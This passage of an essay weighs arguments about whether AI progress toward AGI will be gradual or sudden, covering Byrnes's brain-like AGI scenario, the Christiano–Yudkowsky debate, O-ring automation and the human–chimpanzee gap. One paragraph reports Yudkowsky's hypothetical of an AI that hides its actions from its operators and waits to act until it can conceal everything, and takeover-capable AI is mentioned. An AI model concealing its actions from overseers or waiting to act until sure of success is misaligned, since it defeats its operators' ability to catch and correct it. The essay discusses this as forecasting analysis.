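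He also guesses that one gaming graphics card could train an AGI from scratch. He expects training to take a thousandth of the computing power that developers were using for LLMs in 2022. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 operations, and a thousandth of that is 2 × 10^22. Each of the data-centre chips he mentions can do about 10^15 operations a second, so ten of them would need 23 days. A gaming card perhaps a tenth as fast as one of these chips would need about six years, so training on a single card within a year would require even greater efficiency. Byrnes bases his estimates on his opinions about what the brain computes, which he doesn't defend in the essay.

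To explain why the change would be fast, he uses a formula from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*:

Rate of improvement in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

The usual argument for an intelligence explosion is that AI will add so much skilled effort to improving AI (optimisation power) that it overwhelms the difficulty of improving it (recalcitrance). Byrnes instead expects the difficulty to drop when researchers switch to the right algorithm. If 30 person-years of work remain, a team of 15 can finish in two years without help from AI. If 3 million person-years remain, 15,000 researchers would need two centuries, so a fast takeoff would require AI to do most of the work. Byrnes thinks AIs would also speed up the last part of his scenario, but that they would become good enough to do so only after the main change had happened.

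Byrnes argues that nobody would notice the new method while it was weak because LLMs get a head start by imitating human writing. A method that can't do this has to start from nothing, and it will attract little attention or money until it does something LLMs can't. The table below shows an invented example in which LLMs start at 100 on an index of ability and double every year, while a new method starts at 1 and doubles every month.

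| Month | LLMs | New method | Best AI of either kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1 | 100 |
| 6 | 141 | 64 | 141 |
| 7 | 150 | 128 | 150 |
| 8 | 159 | 256 | 256 |
| 10 | 178 | 1,024 | 1,024 |
| 12 | 200 | 4,096 | 4,096 |

Each method improves smoothly, but the best available AI improves by about 6% a month until month 7, by 71% in month 8, and by 100% a month after that. This discontinuity in the growth rate requires neither self-improvement nor a jump in the new method. Anyone measuring the new method would have seen the change coming, but few people might measure it if it was one of hundreds of obscure research projects.

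The example assumes that the new method keeps up its pace after it overtakes LLMs. Byrnes compares it to AlphaZero, which took a lot of work to bring up to the level of a skilled player and very little more to make strongly superhuman. He also lists ways to improve on a human-level brain, such as giving it more neurons, running it faster, or making copies that share what they learn. One reply, following Christiano's line of argument, is that developers would use these advantages before AI reached the human level, to make up for its other weaknesses. Byrnes answers that a slow takeoff would require an obstacle that let the new AI become impressive but kept it from superintelligence through hundreds of person-years of work, and he can't think of one.

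### Could a weaker version come first?

A commenter on Byrnes's essay proposes such an obstacle. The commenter expects someone to build a useful AI that is a thousand times less efficient than the brain before anyone builds one that is as efficient. It would run on a large cluster of computers, and improving it would take time. More than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming graphics card, someone would use a much larger machine to train a system that could automate big parts of AI research.

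The commenter also questions the comparison with AlphaZero. By his estimate, multiplying its computing power by ten moved it up by 2 to 4 standard deviations on the scale of human Go players, so going from a skilled player to a strongly superhuman one would take about 30 to 300 times the computing power. He expects a smaller gain for AI in general, about 1.2 standard deviations for each tenfold increase. If that rate held, the whole climb of 5.5 standard deviations would take nearly 40,000 times the computing power.

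Whether this would slow progress depends on how large the first impressive system is. Forty thousand times Byrnes's figure of 2 × 10^22 operations is only about forty times what GPT-4 used, and a company with large data centres might find that much computing power quickly. If the first impressive system already fills a data centre, as the commenter expects, further progress has to wait for better algorithms or more chips. This may be the most important disagreement between Byrnes and the commenter, because Byrnes's case for a very sharp takeoff relies heavily on his low estimate of the hardware needed.

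The commenter also doubts that a simple core would be quick to develop. A 30-page guide could explain much of what makes modern LLMs work, but researchers took many years to get them to their present level. In a note added in July 2026, Byrnes says that people exaggerate how much of LLMs' progress came from a long series of small improvements to the algorithms. He attributes the part that did to LLMs' dependence on data and computing power, which he doesn't expect his kind of AI to share. He may be right, but LLMs are the best-documented case of a simple method producing broad abilities, and they developed slowly enough for people to watch it happen.

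Developers could also combine a new method with LLMs. If the hybrid's ability were the sum of the two columns in the table, it would improve by 17% in month 5, then by 24%, 35%, 49% and 64% in the next four months. The final speed would be the same as before, but the growth rate would climb gradually, and the unusual growth would start before the new method was any good by itself.

Byrnes doubts that a mixture would work well. An LLM trained on what Alice says in some situation will tend to say the same thing there, whereas a person who doesn't understand Alice will notice their confusion and say "huh?". Byrnes thinks that reflexively copying her would get in the way of understanding. He points out that deaf children in Nicaragua created a grammatical sign language with none to imitate, while an LLM trained on no grammatical language would never produce any. These examples show that people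 can learn without imitation, but a better learner might still gain from imitating, and people do pick up a great deal by example. Engineers could also let an LLM handle the tasks it does well and pass the rest to the new system.

Chess and Go programs took many years to pass through the human range, and some got close to the top by imitating human play. Byrnes replied to this point by comparing LLMs to the older Go programs and the new paradigm to AlphaGo and its successors. The commenter pointed out that, on this analogy, LLMs would already be doing a large share of human work when the new method overtook them. That would be a less abrupt change than the one Byrnes predicts, in which superintelligence arrives in a world much like today's.

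### Would someone have found it already?

If a simple algorithm could produce superintelligence on cheap hardware, it would be worth a fortune, so one might expect someone to have found it by now. Byrnes concedes that such valuable ideas rarely go undiscovered for long. His exceptions include wheeled suitcases, Bitcoin and the torpedo bat, a baseball bat with its thickest part moved closer to the hands. He adds that statisticians were confused about cause and effect for decades until Judea Pearl and others worked out an elegant way to handle it.

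Examples like these show that people can overlook a simple idea for a long time. But a jump also requires that the idea make an enormous difference when somebody finds it, and wheels on suitcases didn't transform travel. AI Impacts argues more generally that simple inventions can't cause large discontinuities very often, because people have invented many simple things and large discontinuities are rare. The group would find the argument for a simple core compelling if there were strong reason to think intelligence is unusually simple even among inventions, and if simple inventions turned out to have caused jumps that researchers missed. Byrnes's argument from the brain is relevant to the first condition, but a handful of examples is weak evidence for the second.

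Past changes of method in AI are a closer comparison. In *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (Astral Codex Ten, May 2026), Scott Alexander responds to people who think AGI must be far off because it needs a new paradigm by asking how large a change they have in mind. The landmarks he lists include neural networks in the 1950s, the multi-layer perceptron in 1967, modern deep learning in 2010, the transformer in 2017, chatbots in 2022 and models that reason step by step in 2024. He expects AGI to keep neural networks, since the brain is one, and probably deep learning as well. If so, an AGI that wasn't an LLM would still build on most of the same advances as LLMs.

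Alexander estimates the wait for the next big change using Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that the longer something has lasted, the longer it will probably continue. In a common version, if t years have passed since the last such change, the chance of waiting at least x more years is t/(t + x). The transformer came out nine years ago, so the chance of another change that large is 50% within nine years and 25% within three. For a change as large as deep learning, the chance is 50% within 16 years and 25% within about five. He thinks the growing number of researchers should shorten these waits.

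None of this measures how much each new method improved AI when it appeared. Alexander claims that new paradigms have usually allowed existing growth to continue. He says that when one method stops improving with more computing power, developers try the alternatives they already know until one works, and progress resumes from where it stopped. Byrnes thinks the existing curves will be irrelevant, because different algorithms turn computing power into ability at different rates. He cites a 2020 comparison in which transformers and an older design called the LSTM followed separate curves.

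Alexander's essay also contains a reason to expect the next change to be more abrupt than earlier ones. He says that most of the five years between the transformer and ChatGPT went into building larger models, and that the computers for this now exist. Suppose a new method's abilities become clear only with a thousand times the computing power used in its first demonstration. Developers who could only quadruple their computing power each year would need five years to reach that scale, but a company that already owned enough chips could reach it in one training run. The pattern Alexander expects to continue comes partly from a period when developers had to wait for the hardware each new method needed.

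### The Riemann hypothesis

Byrnes also compared the search for a simple core to trying to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Nobody had proved it despite a million-dollar prize. He argued that this didn't mean the proof had to be extraordinarily complicated, since many proofs are elegant in hindsight but took a lot of work to discover.

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis that he had found with the company's Claude model. It was written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The proof filled 175,187 files and about 17 million lines (Rubinstein, *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*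 (2026).

*The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) describes one hard estimate followed by two well-understood steps. The estimate limits how large a certain sum over prime numbers can get. The first step after it shows that a counterexample to one half of the hypothesis would break this limit, and the second uses a known symmetry to cover the other half. To get the estimate for primes up to x, the proof uses chains of about √x "theta lifts", each of which turns one highly symmetrical function into another. When x is 1 million, a chain has about a thousand lifts.

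The first version of the proof was much longer than necessary. Jay (2026), in *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行* for the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI, reported that only 6.6% of it belonged to the final argument and the rest built up background theory. By 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again working with Claude, had rewritten the proof in about 76,000 lines, less than 0.5% of the original length. Jay estimates that this would still come to nearly 1,300 pages of ordinary mathematics.

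Mathematicians don't yet have a complete, human-readable version of the claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis. Rubinstein's 265-page draft guide relies on thirteen hypotheses that it doesn't prove outright. The short derivation in *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026) leaves out the proof of the key arithmetic bound. The number theorist Filippo Nuccio said the argument draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years, and Aaronson expects that distilling the ideas will take years (Torres, 2026, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*).

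So far the proof is not the elegant one that Byrnes thought possible, but it has shrunk rapidly, which is a reason not to judge a problem's complexity by its first solution. The proof's dependence on fifty years of number theory fits Hanson's view better. Even if the new idea turns out to be compact, it may have been useless to anyone who lacked that earlier work. A missing insight about intelligence could likewise be useless until researchers had assembled a lot of other knowledge. They could still see a jump at the end if that knowledge was useless without the insight.

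### What LLMs were never supposed to do

The proof is more of a problem for what *Foom & Doom 1* says about LLMs. Byrnes wrote that their power comes almost entirely from imitating human text, which makes existing human knowledge a natural ceiling for them. He also wrote that it was unclear how to make AI much better beyond that ceiling. He expected LLMs to remain helpful research tools in the same category as Google or the programming library PyTorch. A system that helped prove the Riemann hypothesis has gone beyond existing human knowledge, at least in mathematics, and contributed much more than a search engine does.

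Claude did have expert help. Torres summarises a *Quanta* report that contrasts the months Alpöge spent guiding Claude with the 377 results OpenAI released in October, most of which came from a single prompt. Mathematics is also unusually favourable to AI, because a computer can check a proof and the system can try again if the proof fails.

Byrnes's own test was whether an LLM could write a business plan, found a company and build it up to a billion dollars a year in revenue with no human intervention. He said LLMs would never be able to do this, whatever developers added to them. Success at proofs is only indirect evidence on this question, because the feedback a company gets is slow and ambiguous. He also predicted that LLMs would never become superintelligent, though he admitted he could be wrong.

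Two weeks after the Riemann proof, Byrnes repeated in *My AGI safety research* (4 December 2026) that the "secret sauce" of human intelligence is a fairly uniform learning algorithm centred on the cortex, and that it is more powerful than LLMs. The proof is consistent with this view, because an LLM can be very good at mathematics and still learn much less efficiently than a person.

The proof does make it more likely that LLMs would help to find such an algorithm. In 2025 Byrnes doubted that LLMs would discover it themselves, and said he wasn't sure it mattered, since he was mainly worried about what would happen afterwards. But whether LLMs find it affects whether progress jumps, because LLMs good enough to find a new paradigm would probably already be speeding up other AI research. AI would then be improving faster before the new method arrived, and the method would have to beat a steeper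 trend to count as a discontinuity.

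## Does intelligence work only when every part is in place?

A discovery doesn't have to be deep to cause a jump if it supplies a missing part. A car that is complete except for its fuel pump won't move. Issa Rice's wiki page *Missing gear for intelligence* separates this argument from the case for a simple core. A simple core would be most of intelligence, while a missing part may be very little of it, with most of the gain coming from what other people had already built.

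In a remark quoted on the page, Yudkowsky says that removing a few simple gears, 2% of a machine's mass, can reduce its performance by far more than 2%. For example, children who grow up without human contact lack only what other people would have taught them, which he regards as a shallow part of the machinery. He concedes that evolution can't have left a gear literally missing, because all our ancestors had working brains. Engineers, however, can spend years on a machine that doesn't work yet, so this form of the argument has to rest on how people build AI rather than on how brains evolved.

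Another argument on the page comes from the researcher Wei Dai. He argues that the mathematician John von Neumann must have had a brain built much like a typical professor's, so a few adjustments to an AI's design might make it far better at science, and a small project could find them first. The example is a reason to think small changes can matter a great deal. But it gives no reason to think an AI would be useless until somebody made the last adjustment, because a typical professor is already very useful.

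### Guns, aeroplanes and atomic bombs

Most technologies are useful long before they are complete. The arquebus, an early gun of the 15th century, was easier to use than a crossbow and did more damage, but it fired more slowly and much less accurately. Muskets and rifles followed. Particular inventions arrived quickly, but each improved a weapon that already worked.

Powered flight came much more suddenly. Within a few years, the Wright brothers tested wing shapes in a wind tunnel, built a light enough engine and worked out how to control an aeroplane. There are few useful stages between a glider and an aeroplane, but the main reason for the suddenness was probably that hardly anyone was working on the problem. With more competitors, different people would have made these advances at different times.

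More effort would not have helped much with nuclear weapons, because the physics allowed few intermediate stages. In 1944, Manhattan Project scientists discovered that their plutonium would start reacting too early in the simple design they had planned. Until they learned to compress it with explosives, the plutonium was useless for a bomb.

AI doesn't look much like flight in 1903, because companies spend so much on it. In a debate with Yudkowsky, Christiano said that anyone hoping to leap ahead would be competing with an industry that had invested trillions of dollars in research (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021). But a missing part of AI could still lie in an area that the big companies ignore, just as few people worked on aeroplanes while many worked on balloons and airships.

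The clearest example in this debate of a missing part is whole brain emulation, which would mean scanning a human brain in enough detail to run a working copy on a computer. *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities* gives it as a likely case, because getting 99% of the way there would presumably provide far less than 99% of the abilities. *Discontinuous paths* compares emulation to stealing a technology instead of designing it. If an advanced civilisation kept its nanotechnology locked up nearby, people might get gradually better at picking the lock for years without gaining any nanotechnology, then get all of it when the lock opened. The author finds it strange that many people also expect a jump from human-designed AI, for entirely different reasons.

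People who copy a brain without understanding it can't rearrange an incomplete copy into something useful, whereas AI developers can redesign an incomplete system to work without the parts it lacks, and customers will pay them to do so.

### When the parts multiply

Suppose an AI has five parts, each scored from 0 to 1. Four score 1 and the fifth scores 0.2. If the parts contribute separately, overall ability is their average, 0.84, and completing the fifth part raises it by 19%. If each part is useless without the others, the product of the scores is a better model of overall ability. That product is 0.2, and completing the fifth part raises it fivefold.

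This gain doesn't have to be sudden. If the fifth part improves from 0.2 to 0.3, then 0.4 and so on, the product takes the same values. If all five parts improve together, the product accelerates without a break, from 0.03 when each part is at 0.5 to 0.08 at 0.6, 0.17 at 0.7, 0.33 at 0.8 and 0.59 at 0.9. Multiplication makes a sudden improvement in one part more important, but the product jumps only if the last part itself arrives all at once.

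A sudden fivefold gain would equal 17 years of earlier progress if overall ability had been growing by 10% a year, but only a little over two years if it had been doubling every year.

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) scores AI models on ten abilities that psychologists test in people. Each ability counts for a tenth of the total, so GPT-5 got 57% overall despite getting zero for storing new long-term memories. The paper compares a mind to an engine held back by its weakest parts, and warns that an AI that scored 90% but couldn't store such memories would still have a kind of amnesia. *From Checklists to Clusters* (Reynolds, 2025) objects to the equal weights for the same reason, and doubts that anyone could call such a system generally intelligent.

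Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, recalculated the scores so that strengths make up less for weaknesses. One of his measures is the geometric mean, which for ten abilities is the tenth root of their product. On his figures, GPT-5 has an average of 58 but a geometric mean of 16, which would be zero if he had not replaced its zero for storing memories with a millionth of full marks. He then imagines a successor that scores 30 for storing memories and is otherwise identical. Its average would be 61 and its geometric mean about 55.

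Much of that increase depends on what replaces the zero. If Fourati had used a hundredth of full marks instead of a millionth, GPT-5's geometric mean would have been 39. The improvement in memory would then have raised the mean by about 40% instead of more than tripling it.

His formula also assumes that the abilities depend on one another in this way, and is not a test of whether they do. A car with no fuel pump is useless, but GPT-5 scored zero on storing memories and a great many people still found it useful. Long-term memory was evidently not essential in that sense for the work they gave it, though it may be for other work.

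### Is a slightly worse version available slightly earlier?

Christiano argues that somebody will build a slightly worse AGI first. This also applies to an AGI with missing parts, because developers have strong incentives to work around whatever is missing. If a company could raise the money to train an AI capable of taking over the world, then six months earlier someone could have raised half as much to train one that could transform the world but not take it over, and made enormous profits for those six months. If one ability makes everything else more useful, designers will also accept higher costs or slower systems to get it early.

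Yudkowsky called this reasoning invalid. He argued that a precursor with 19 of the 20 necessary insights needn't have 95% of the final system's intelligence, let alone 95% of its effect on the world. He suggested that no cryptocurrency had almost all of Bitcoin's ideas a year before Bitcoin and handled a tenth as many transactions. He also said that the Wright brothers had built prototypes, but none that flew 80% more slowly than their successful plane.

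He is right that counting insights is a poor way to predict ability, but his examples show how little a new technology may do when it first works. The Wrights' longest flight on their first day of powered flying lasted 59 seconds. Bitcoin started in January 2009, and in May 2010 someone paid 10,000 bitcoins for two pizzas. In both cases, the last part made the technology work, but only badly, and the technology needed years of further development to become important.

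Christiano expects developers to build the first version of a technology somewhat before it would have a very large impact, and then to improve it gradually. He considers this timing the key question. His example in 2021 was Codex, OpenAI's programming assistant, whose first version he considered almost useless.

Yudkowsky also argued that some effects appear only once an ability is complete. An AI that can hide 95% of what it is doing has a reason to wait, because its operators may catch it, while one that can hide everything has a reason to act. The weaker AI might exist only a few hours before the stronger one, and nobody would have seen it attempt a smaller version of what the stronger one does. This is plausible for actions that an AI would delay until it was sure of success, but much less plausible for commercial software, which companies can sell while it still makes mistakes.

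### Starting high

A missing part causes an important jump only if the completed system is powerful as soon as it works. AI Impacts calls this "starting high". New technologies start high in some respects. The first aeroplane couldn't go very far or fast, but it was 40 feet wide, and nobody had to build a series of tiny ones first. AGI might start high in more important respects, since it would be a very new kind of technology and its mature form would be extremely powerful.

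AI Impacts thinks this is unlikely because an important new ability usually serves some purpose that people were already pursuing by other means. If AGI suddenly had a trait that could revolutionise the economy, people's ability to turn resources into profit would also jump, and such broad measures rarely do. The group adds that if an ideal AGI would be much smarter than a person, then people show that lesser general intelligences can work. It would take the argument more seriously if historical data showed that valuable technologies tend to be highly valuable from the start.

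AI Impacts concludes that copying software can amplify a jump in progress that has some other cause, but can hardly create one. A company with one AGI could quickly run a huge number of copies, as it could with any software. A new audio player, for example, can spread to millions of computers, but on each one it replaces a player that was only slightly worse.

A better reason to expect AGI to be highly capable from the start is that AI already has strengths people lack. Yudkowsky points out that our ancestors couldn't write computer code or do precise arithmetic when they first began to think deeply. An AI could have both abilities before it became general. As with Ruthenis's general core, a missing part added to a current LLM could draw on everything the model already had, so even a clumsy first version might do a lot of work better than people.

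### Helping a worker and replacing one

AI Impacts considers a related argument about "uneven skills". A machine can replace a person at a task only once it is good enough at every part of it, and by then it will be much better than a person at some parts. For example, by the time self-driving cars are safe enough for all conditions, they may be far better than people at noticing bicycles. Cyclists could become safer quite suddenly as these cars become common.

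Economists describe work like this with the O-ring model. In *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, Imas traces it to a 1993 paper by Michael Kremer, who named it after the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. In the model, the qualities of the separate tasks multiply, so doing one badly spoils the rest. Imas gives the example of a drummer who is mostly on the beat, whose occasional mistakes spoil the whole performance.

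Suppose a job consists of five such tasks. An AI does four perfectly and the fifth at 0.2, while a person does all five at 0.8. The AI alone produces 0.2 and the person alone 0.33, so the AI can't replace the person. But if the AI does the first four tasks and the person does the fifth, they produce 0.8. Perfecting the AI then raises output by only 25%, because the person was already doing the task it did badly. AI Impacts similarly argues that navigation won't suddenly improve when cars drive themselves, because drivers already use computers to find their way.

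AI Impacts admits that a person can't make use of all of a machine's strengths. A computer's speed doesn't help a slow human driver if the computer can't drive safely. Suppose each of the five tasks takes a person an eight-hour day and takes an AI a minute. The person needs five days alone, or just over one day with an AI that can do four of the tasks. An AI that can do all five finishes in five minutes, almost a hundred times as fast as the person and the AI working together.

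Christiano answered that by the time people drop out of a process entirely, they will be improving its output only modestly. The AI might first handle the easy cases of the fifth task, then most of the others, leaving the person fewer and fewer. Yudkowsky replied that this poorly describes how cars replaced horses or how people stopped being needed in Go. Whether it describes AI depends on the last task having easy cases that an AI can take over first. If an employer requires a person to approve every result, for instance, that person may remain a bottleneck until the employer removes the rule.

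Firms may also adopt AI suddenly even if it improves gradually. *O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) models jobs in which the qualities of tasks multiply and workers who hand over one task spend more time on the others. Automating one task changes the value of automating the rest, so a firm may profit from automating several at once. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) finds that productivity can rise out of proportion to AI's quality when firms let AI carry out several consecutive steps by itself.

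Firms will jump at different times, so a jump at one firm doesn't imply a jump in the whole economy. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, expects the tasks that AI can't yet do, the "weak links", to delay the large gains, because growth will accelerate only after AI has taken over the vast majority of them. On this view, growth could later be very fast, but the last weak links need not disappear together.

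### Parts named as missing in 2025 and 2026

Some parts that earlier models lacked have since arrived. These are some of the scores that Hendrycks and colleagues gave, each out of 10.

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Seeing and making images | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing and speaking | 0 | 6 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |

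Vision and hearing are the clearest additions, and both were only partial. GPT-5 could recognise and generate images, but it scored zero for reasoning about them. The total score across all ten abilities rose from 27 to 57, and 10 of those 30 points came directly from the new senses. We can't tell from two models released more than two years apart how steady the improvement was, but there is no sign that vision or hearing caused a jump in the other abilities. Mathematics and reading rose to full marks, but better training is a likelier explanation for that than the new senses.

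Reasoning also improved in stages, though very quickly. OpenAI reportedly had a prototype of a step-by-step reasoning model about ten months before it released one. Hendrycks and colleagues still listed abstract reasoning among the barriers to AGI, citing the ARC-AGI puzzles. GPT-5 Pro solved about 18% of the second version of the puzzles, Fourati reports, and by late 2026 the best model had nearly solved it.

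The most prominent candidate left is continual learning, the ability to keep learning from experience after training, and the long-term memory it requires. In *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that weaknesses here may be holding AI back in a way they never held people back, and that something may "click" once developers fix them. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) still lists memory storage as a prominent weakness, but its evidence comes from systems from 2024 and 2025, so it can't show how much newer models have improved.

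Developers already have substitutes for continual learning, such as giving models enormous amounts of text to work from at once or letting them search stored documents. Hendrycks and colleagues call these workarounds inefficient and expect them to fail on tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated context. An AI with extensive notes may still work like an employee on their first day. But by late 2026, AI agents often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, so the substitutes, or whatever has supplemented them, already make up for much of what is missing. Real continual learning would cause a jump only if it worked much better than they do.

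A slightly worse memory could still make an AI much worse. Suppose an AI learns one lesson a day and keeps a fixed share of everything it knows from each day to the next. If it keeps 50%, it will never hold more than two lessons. If it keeps 90%, the limit is ten, and if it keeps 99%, the limit is a hundred. Raising the share from 90% to 99% in one release would raise the limit tenfold, but the AI would need months to accumulate the extra lessons, and people could watch it improve. But a thousand copies that did different work and shared everything they learned could collect a hundred lessons in less than three hours.

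## Does the gap between humans and chimpanzees show a threshold?

General intelligence has already appeared once, in human evolution, and people who expect a jump in AI rely on that case more than on any other. Their argument has four steps:

1. Human and chimpanzee brains have the same main parts, though ours are three or four times as large.
2. The two lineages split only 6 or 7 million years ago, while animals have had brains for around 600 million years.
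3. Humans have built nuclear power stations and walked on the Moon, while chimpanzees fish for termites with sticks.
4. Near the human level, therefore, small improvements to a mind bring enormous gains, and AI developers may come across similar ones.

The last step conflates what a single mind can work out with what a species achieves with that ability. Either could have jumped without the other, and a jump in evolution might not happen again in machines that people are deliberately improving.

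### Brains and dates

A chimpanzee's brain has a volume of about 400 cubic centimetres and about 28 billion neurons, compared with about 1,350 cubic centimetres and 86 billion neurons for a human brain. Neuron counts are a poor guide to intelligence across all animals. An African elephant has about 250 billion neurons, though most are in its cerebellum, which helps to control movement, and its cortex has only about a third as many as ours. The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel, who made many of these counts, describes the human brain as a scaled-up primate brain, with about as many neurons as expected for its size.

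| Ancestor | Approximate date | Approximate brain volume |
|---|---|---|
| Australopithecus afarensis | 3 million years ago | 450 cm³ |
| Early Homo erectus | 1.8 million years ago | 600–900 cm³ |
| Early Homo sapiens | 300,000 years ago | 1,300–1,400 cm³ |

The achievements that make the gap so striking came long after the biological changes that are supposed to explain them. Farming began about 12,000 years ago, so 96% of the time since human brains reached their present size passed before anyone farmed. The brain's shape kept changing for longer, but it was modern by 35,000 years ago. People took up farming independently in several parts of the world within a few thousand years of the end of the last ice age, which suggests that climate and population mattered more than any new change in the brain.

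Comparing living species also makes the change look more abrupt than it was. As *Insights into human evolution from 60 years of research on chimpanzees* points out, chimpanzees are our cousins, not our ancestors. Both lineages have kept evolving, and fossils of African apes from around the time of the split are so scarce that reconstructions of the common ancestor remain speculative. All the other species on our side of the split are extinct. If *Homo erectus* were still alive, we might see a range of abilities instead of a gap.

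### Returns on cognitive investment

Yudkowsky gives the most careful version of the argument in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013). He asks how much extra problem-solving ability a mind gets from a larger brain, a faster brain or better algorithms, and whether it could use that ability to improve itself further. He calls these gains returns on cognitive investment. In evolution, the investment is natural selection and the energy that animals use to run their brains.

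Yudkowsky thinks humans are more intelligent than chimpanzees mostly because our brains use better algorithms, meaning better ways of processing information, rather than because they are larger. He argues that organs can change size quickly under strong selection, so if making an Australopithecus's brain four times as large had been enough to make it as intelligent as a human, our ancestors would have evolved human-level intelligence much sooner.

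He still thinks the growth of the brain is informative. The brain uses about 20% of the body's energy. Suppose a mutation lets it do the same work with 19%. If extra thinking were of little use, brains would shrink, and the body would use the saved energy for something else, such as fighting disease. In our lineage, brains grew, so better algorithms must have made additional brain tissue more valuable. This resembles the Jevons paradox in economics, in which people may end up spending more on lighting when lamps become more efficient.

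Yudkowsky also sees no sign that intelligence became harder to improve. He estimates that 3.2 million years separate Australopithecus from Homo erectus, and 1.8 million separate Homo erectus from us. He admits that these two steps may not be equal improvements, but argues that genetics limits how small the benefit of each change can have been. A mutation that gives its carriers a reproductive advantage of s has about a 2s chance of spreading through the whole population. This takes about 2 ln(N)/s generations, where N is the population size.

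In a population of 500,000, a mutation with a 3% advantage has a 6% chance of spreading and takes about 875 generations, or 22,000 years, to do so. With a 0.3% advantage, it has a 0.6% chance and takes about 220,000 years. If the benefit of each improvement had fallen steeply as brains got better, the evolution of intelligence would have nearly stopped. Other species would also have had time to catch up. Many animals are poisonous, for example, and none has got far ahead of the rest.

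A sceptic might answer that evolution was lucky, since observers exist only on planets where intelligence evolved, even if it hardly ever does. Yudkowsky replies with an example in which people have five hours to pick five locks, some of which normally take ten hours and others a hundred. The few who succeed will have spent about as long on the ten-hour locks as on the hundred-hour ones. Very improbable steps in evolution should likewise be spread out over Earth's history, and the few million years since Australopithecus are too short to contain one.

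The fossil record of our ancestors' brains is good evidence that intelligence didn't become drastically harder to improve near the human level, but it isn't evidence of a jump. Yudkowsky describes the growth of those brains as linear or moderately accelerating. His forecast of a sudden takeoff also depends on an AI taking over the work of natural selection and speeding up as it improves itself. He expects any such AI either to stall or to take off, with little in between. Fossils can't test that part of the theory, because our ancestors never redesigned their own brains.

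### Did individual ability jump?

Darwin thought the mental difference between humans and the higher animals was "one of degree and not of kind". In 2008, Derek Penn, Keith Holyoak and Daniel Povinelli called this a mistake. They argued that many animals respond to relations they can perceive, such as one object being larger than another, but that only humans reason about relations between relations. In one test, an animal sees two identical shapes and has to choose another identical pair over a pair of different shapes, though none of the new shapes resembles the first two. Some baboons have learned this, but only after thousands of trials.

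Robert Berwick and Noam Chomsky attribute the difference between humans and chimpanzees to language. In a 2016 book, they trace grammar to a single operation called Merge, which combines two items into a unit that can itself be combined with something else. "The" and "dog" make "the dog", which can join "saw", and so on without limit. They think Merge has no halfway version and that a small change in the brain produced it. If they are right, one human ability is all-or-nothing. Other researchers propose intermediate stages, such as a protolanguage with words but hardly any grammar.

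Recent work with apes has narrowed the gap somewhat. In 2025, Mélissa Berthet and colleagues reported that wild bonobos combine calls so that one modifies the meaning of another, which many people had thought only humans did extensively. In 2024, Edwin van Leeuwen and colleagues gave 66 chimpanzees a box that released peanuts if they held open a drawer and put a ball in it. None worked this out in three months, but after the researchers trained a few to demonstrate it, 14 others learned. Chimpanzees can therefore learn a skill from one another that they fail to invent themselves, which some researchers had doubted.

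The most direct comparison of individual ability comes from 2007, when Esther Herrmann and colleagues gave the same set of tests to about a hundred chimpanzees and a hundred two-year-old children. The two groups did about equally well on problems about space, quantity and cause, but the children did far better on tasks that involved communicating or learning from someone else. This suggests that humans' early advantage is mainly in learning from other people. It doesn't show that adults reason no better than chimpanzees, because two-year-olds are still developing.

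AI Impacts says it would take the chimpanzee argument more seriously if individual humans turned out to be radically better than apes on particular measures of cognition, and if this explained human success better than our ability to share innovations does. The first condition may well hold for grammar and abstract reasoning. But even a difference in kind between living species could have developed gradually in species now extinct, so experiments on living species can't show that ability jumped.

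### Did the payoff jump?

The evidence is better for a jump in what humans achieved. In *The cultural evolution of technology*, Boyd, Richerson and Henrich attribute much of our species' rapid spread across the globe to cumulative culture, in which people gradually improve the technologies they inherit. They observe that, until recently, human artefacts weren't obviously more complex than those of some animals with limited minds and no cultural learning. Culture had the advantage of producing useful tools much faster than genetic evolution could.

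Henrich uses the example of Robert Burke and William Wills, explorers who ran out of food in the Australian interior in 1861. They tried to live on nardoo, a fern that the local Yandruwandha people ate, but didn't know how to prepare it, and both died. Their companion John King survived because the Yandruwandha took him in. The explorers had the same kind of brain as the Yandruwandha, but lacked the knowledge that the Yandruwandha had built up over generations.

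Culture can produce a threshold effect even if individual minds improve smoothly, because a modest improvement in learning can let a species keep inventions it would otherwise lose. Suppose everyone who has a skill tries to teach it to two others, and each learner succeeds 45% of the time. Each skilled person then produces 0.9 successors on average. If 100 people have the skill now, about 35 will have it after ten generations, and eventually nobody will. If learners succeed 55% of the time, the average rises to 1.1, and about 260 people will have the skill after ten generations.

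Having more teachers has the same effect as being better at learning. A male chimpanzee may see only about 20 adult males use tools in his lifetime, while a hunter-gatherer may see more than 300. *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, a post about Christiano's case for continuity, cites work by Lewis and Laland on the accuracy of copying. If each person in a chain copies a skill correctly 90% of the time, the first failure comes at the tenth copy on average, and at 95% it comes at the twentieth.

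The benefits still came slowly by most standards. Early stone tools changed so little over hundreds of thousands of years that some archaeologists doubt their makers were accumulating improvements at all. The change, like the Industrial Revolution, looks sudden only on a long enough time scale.

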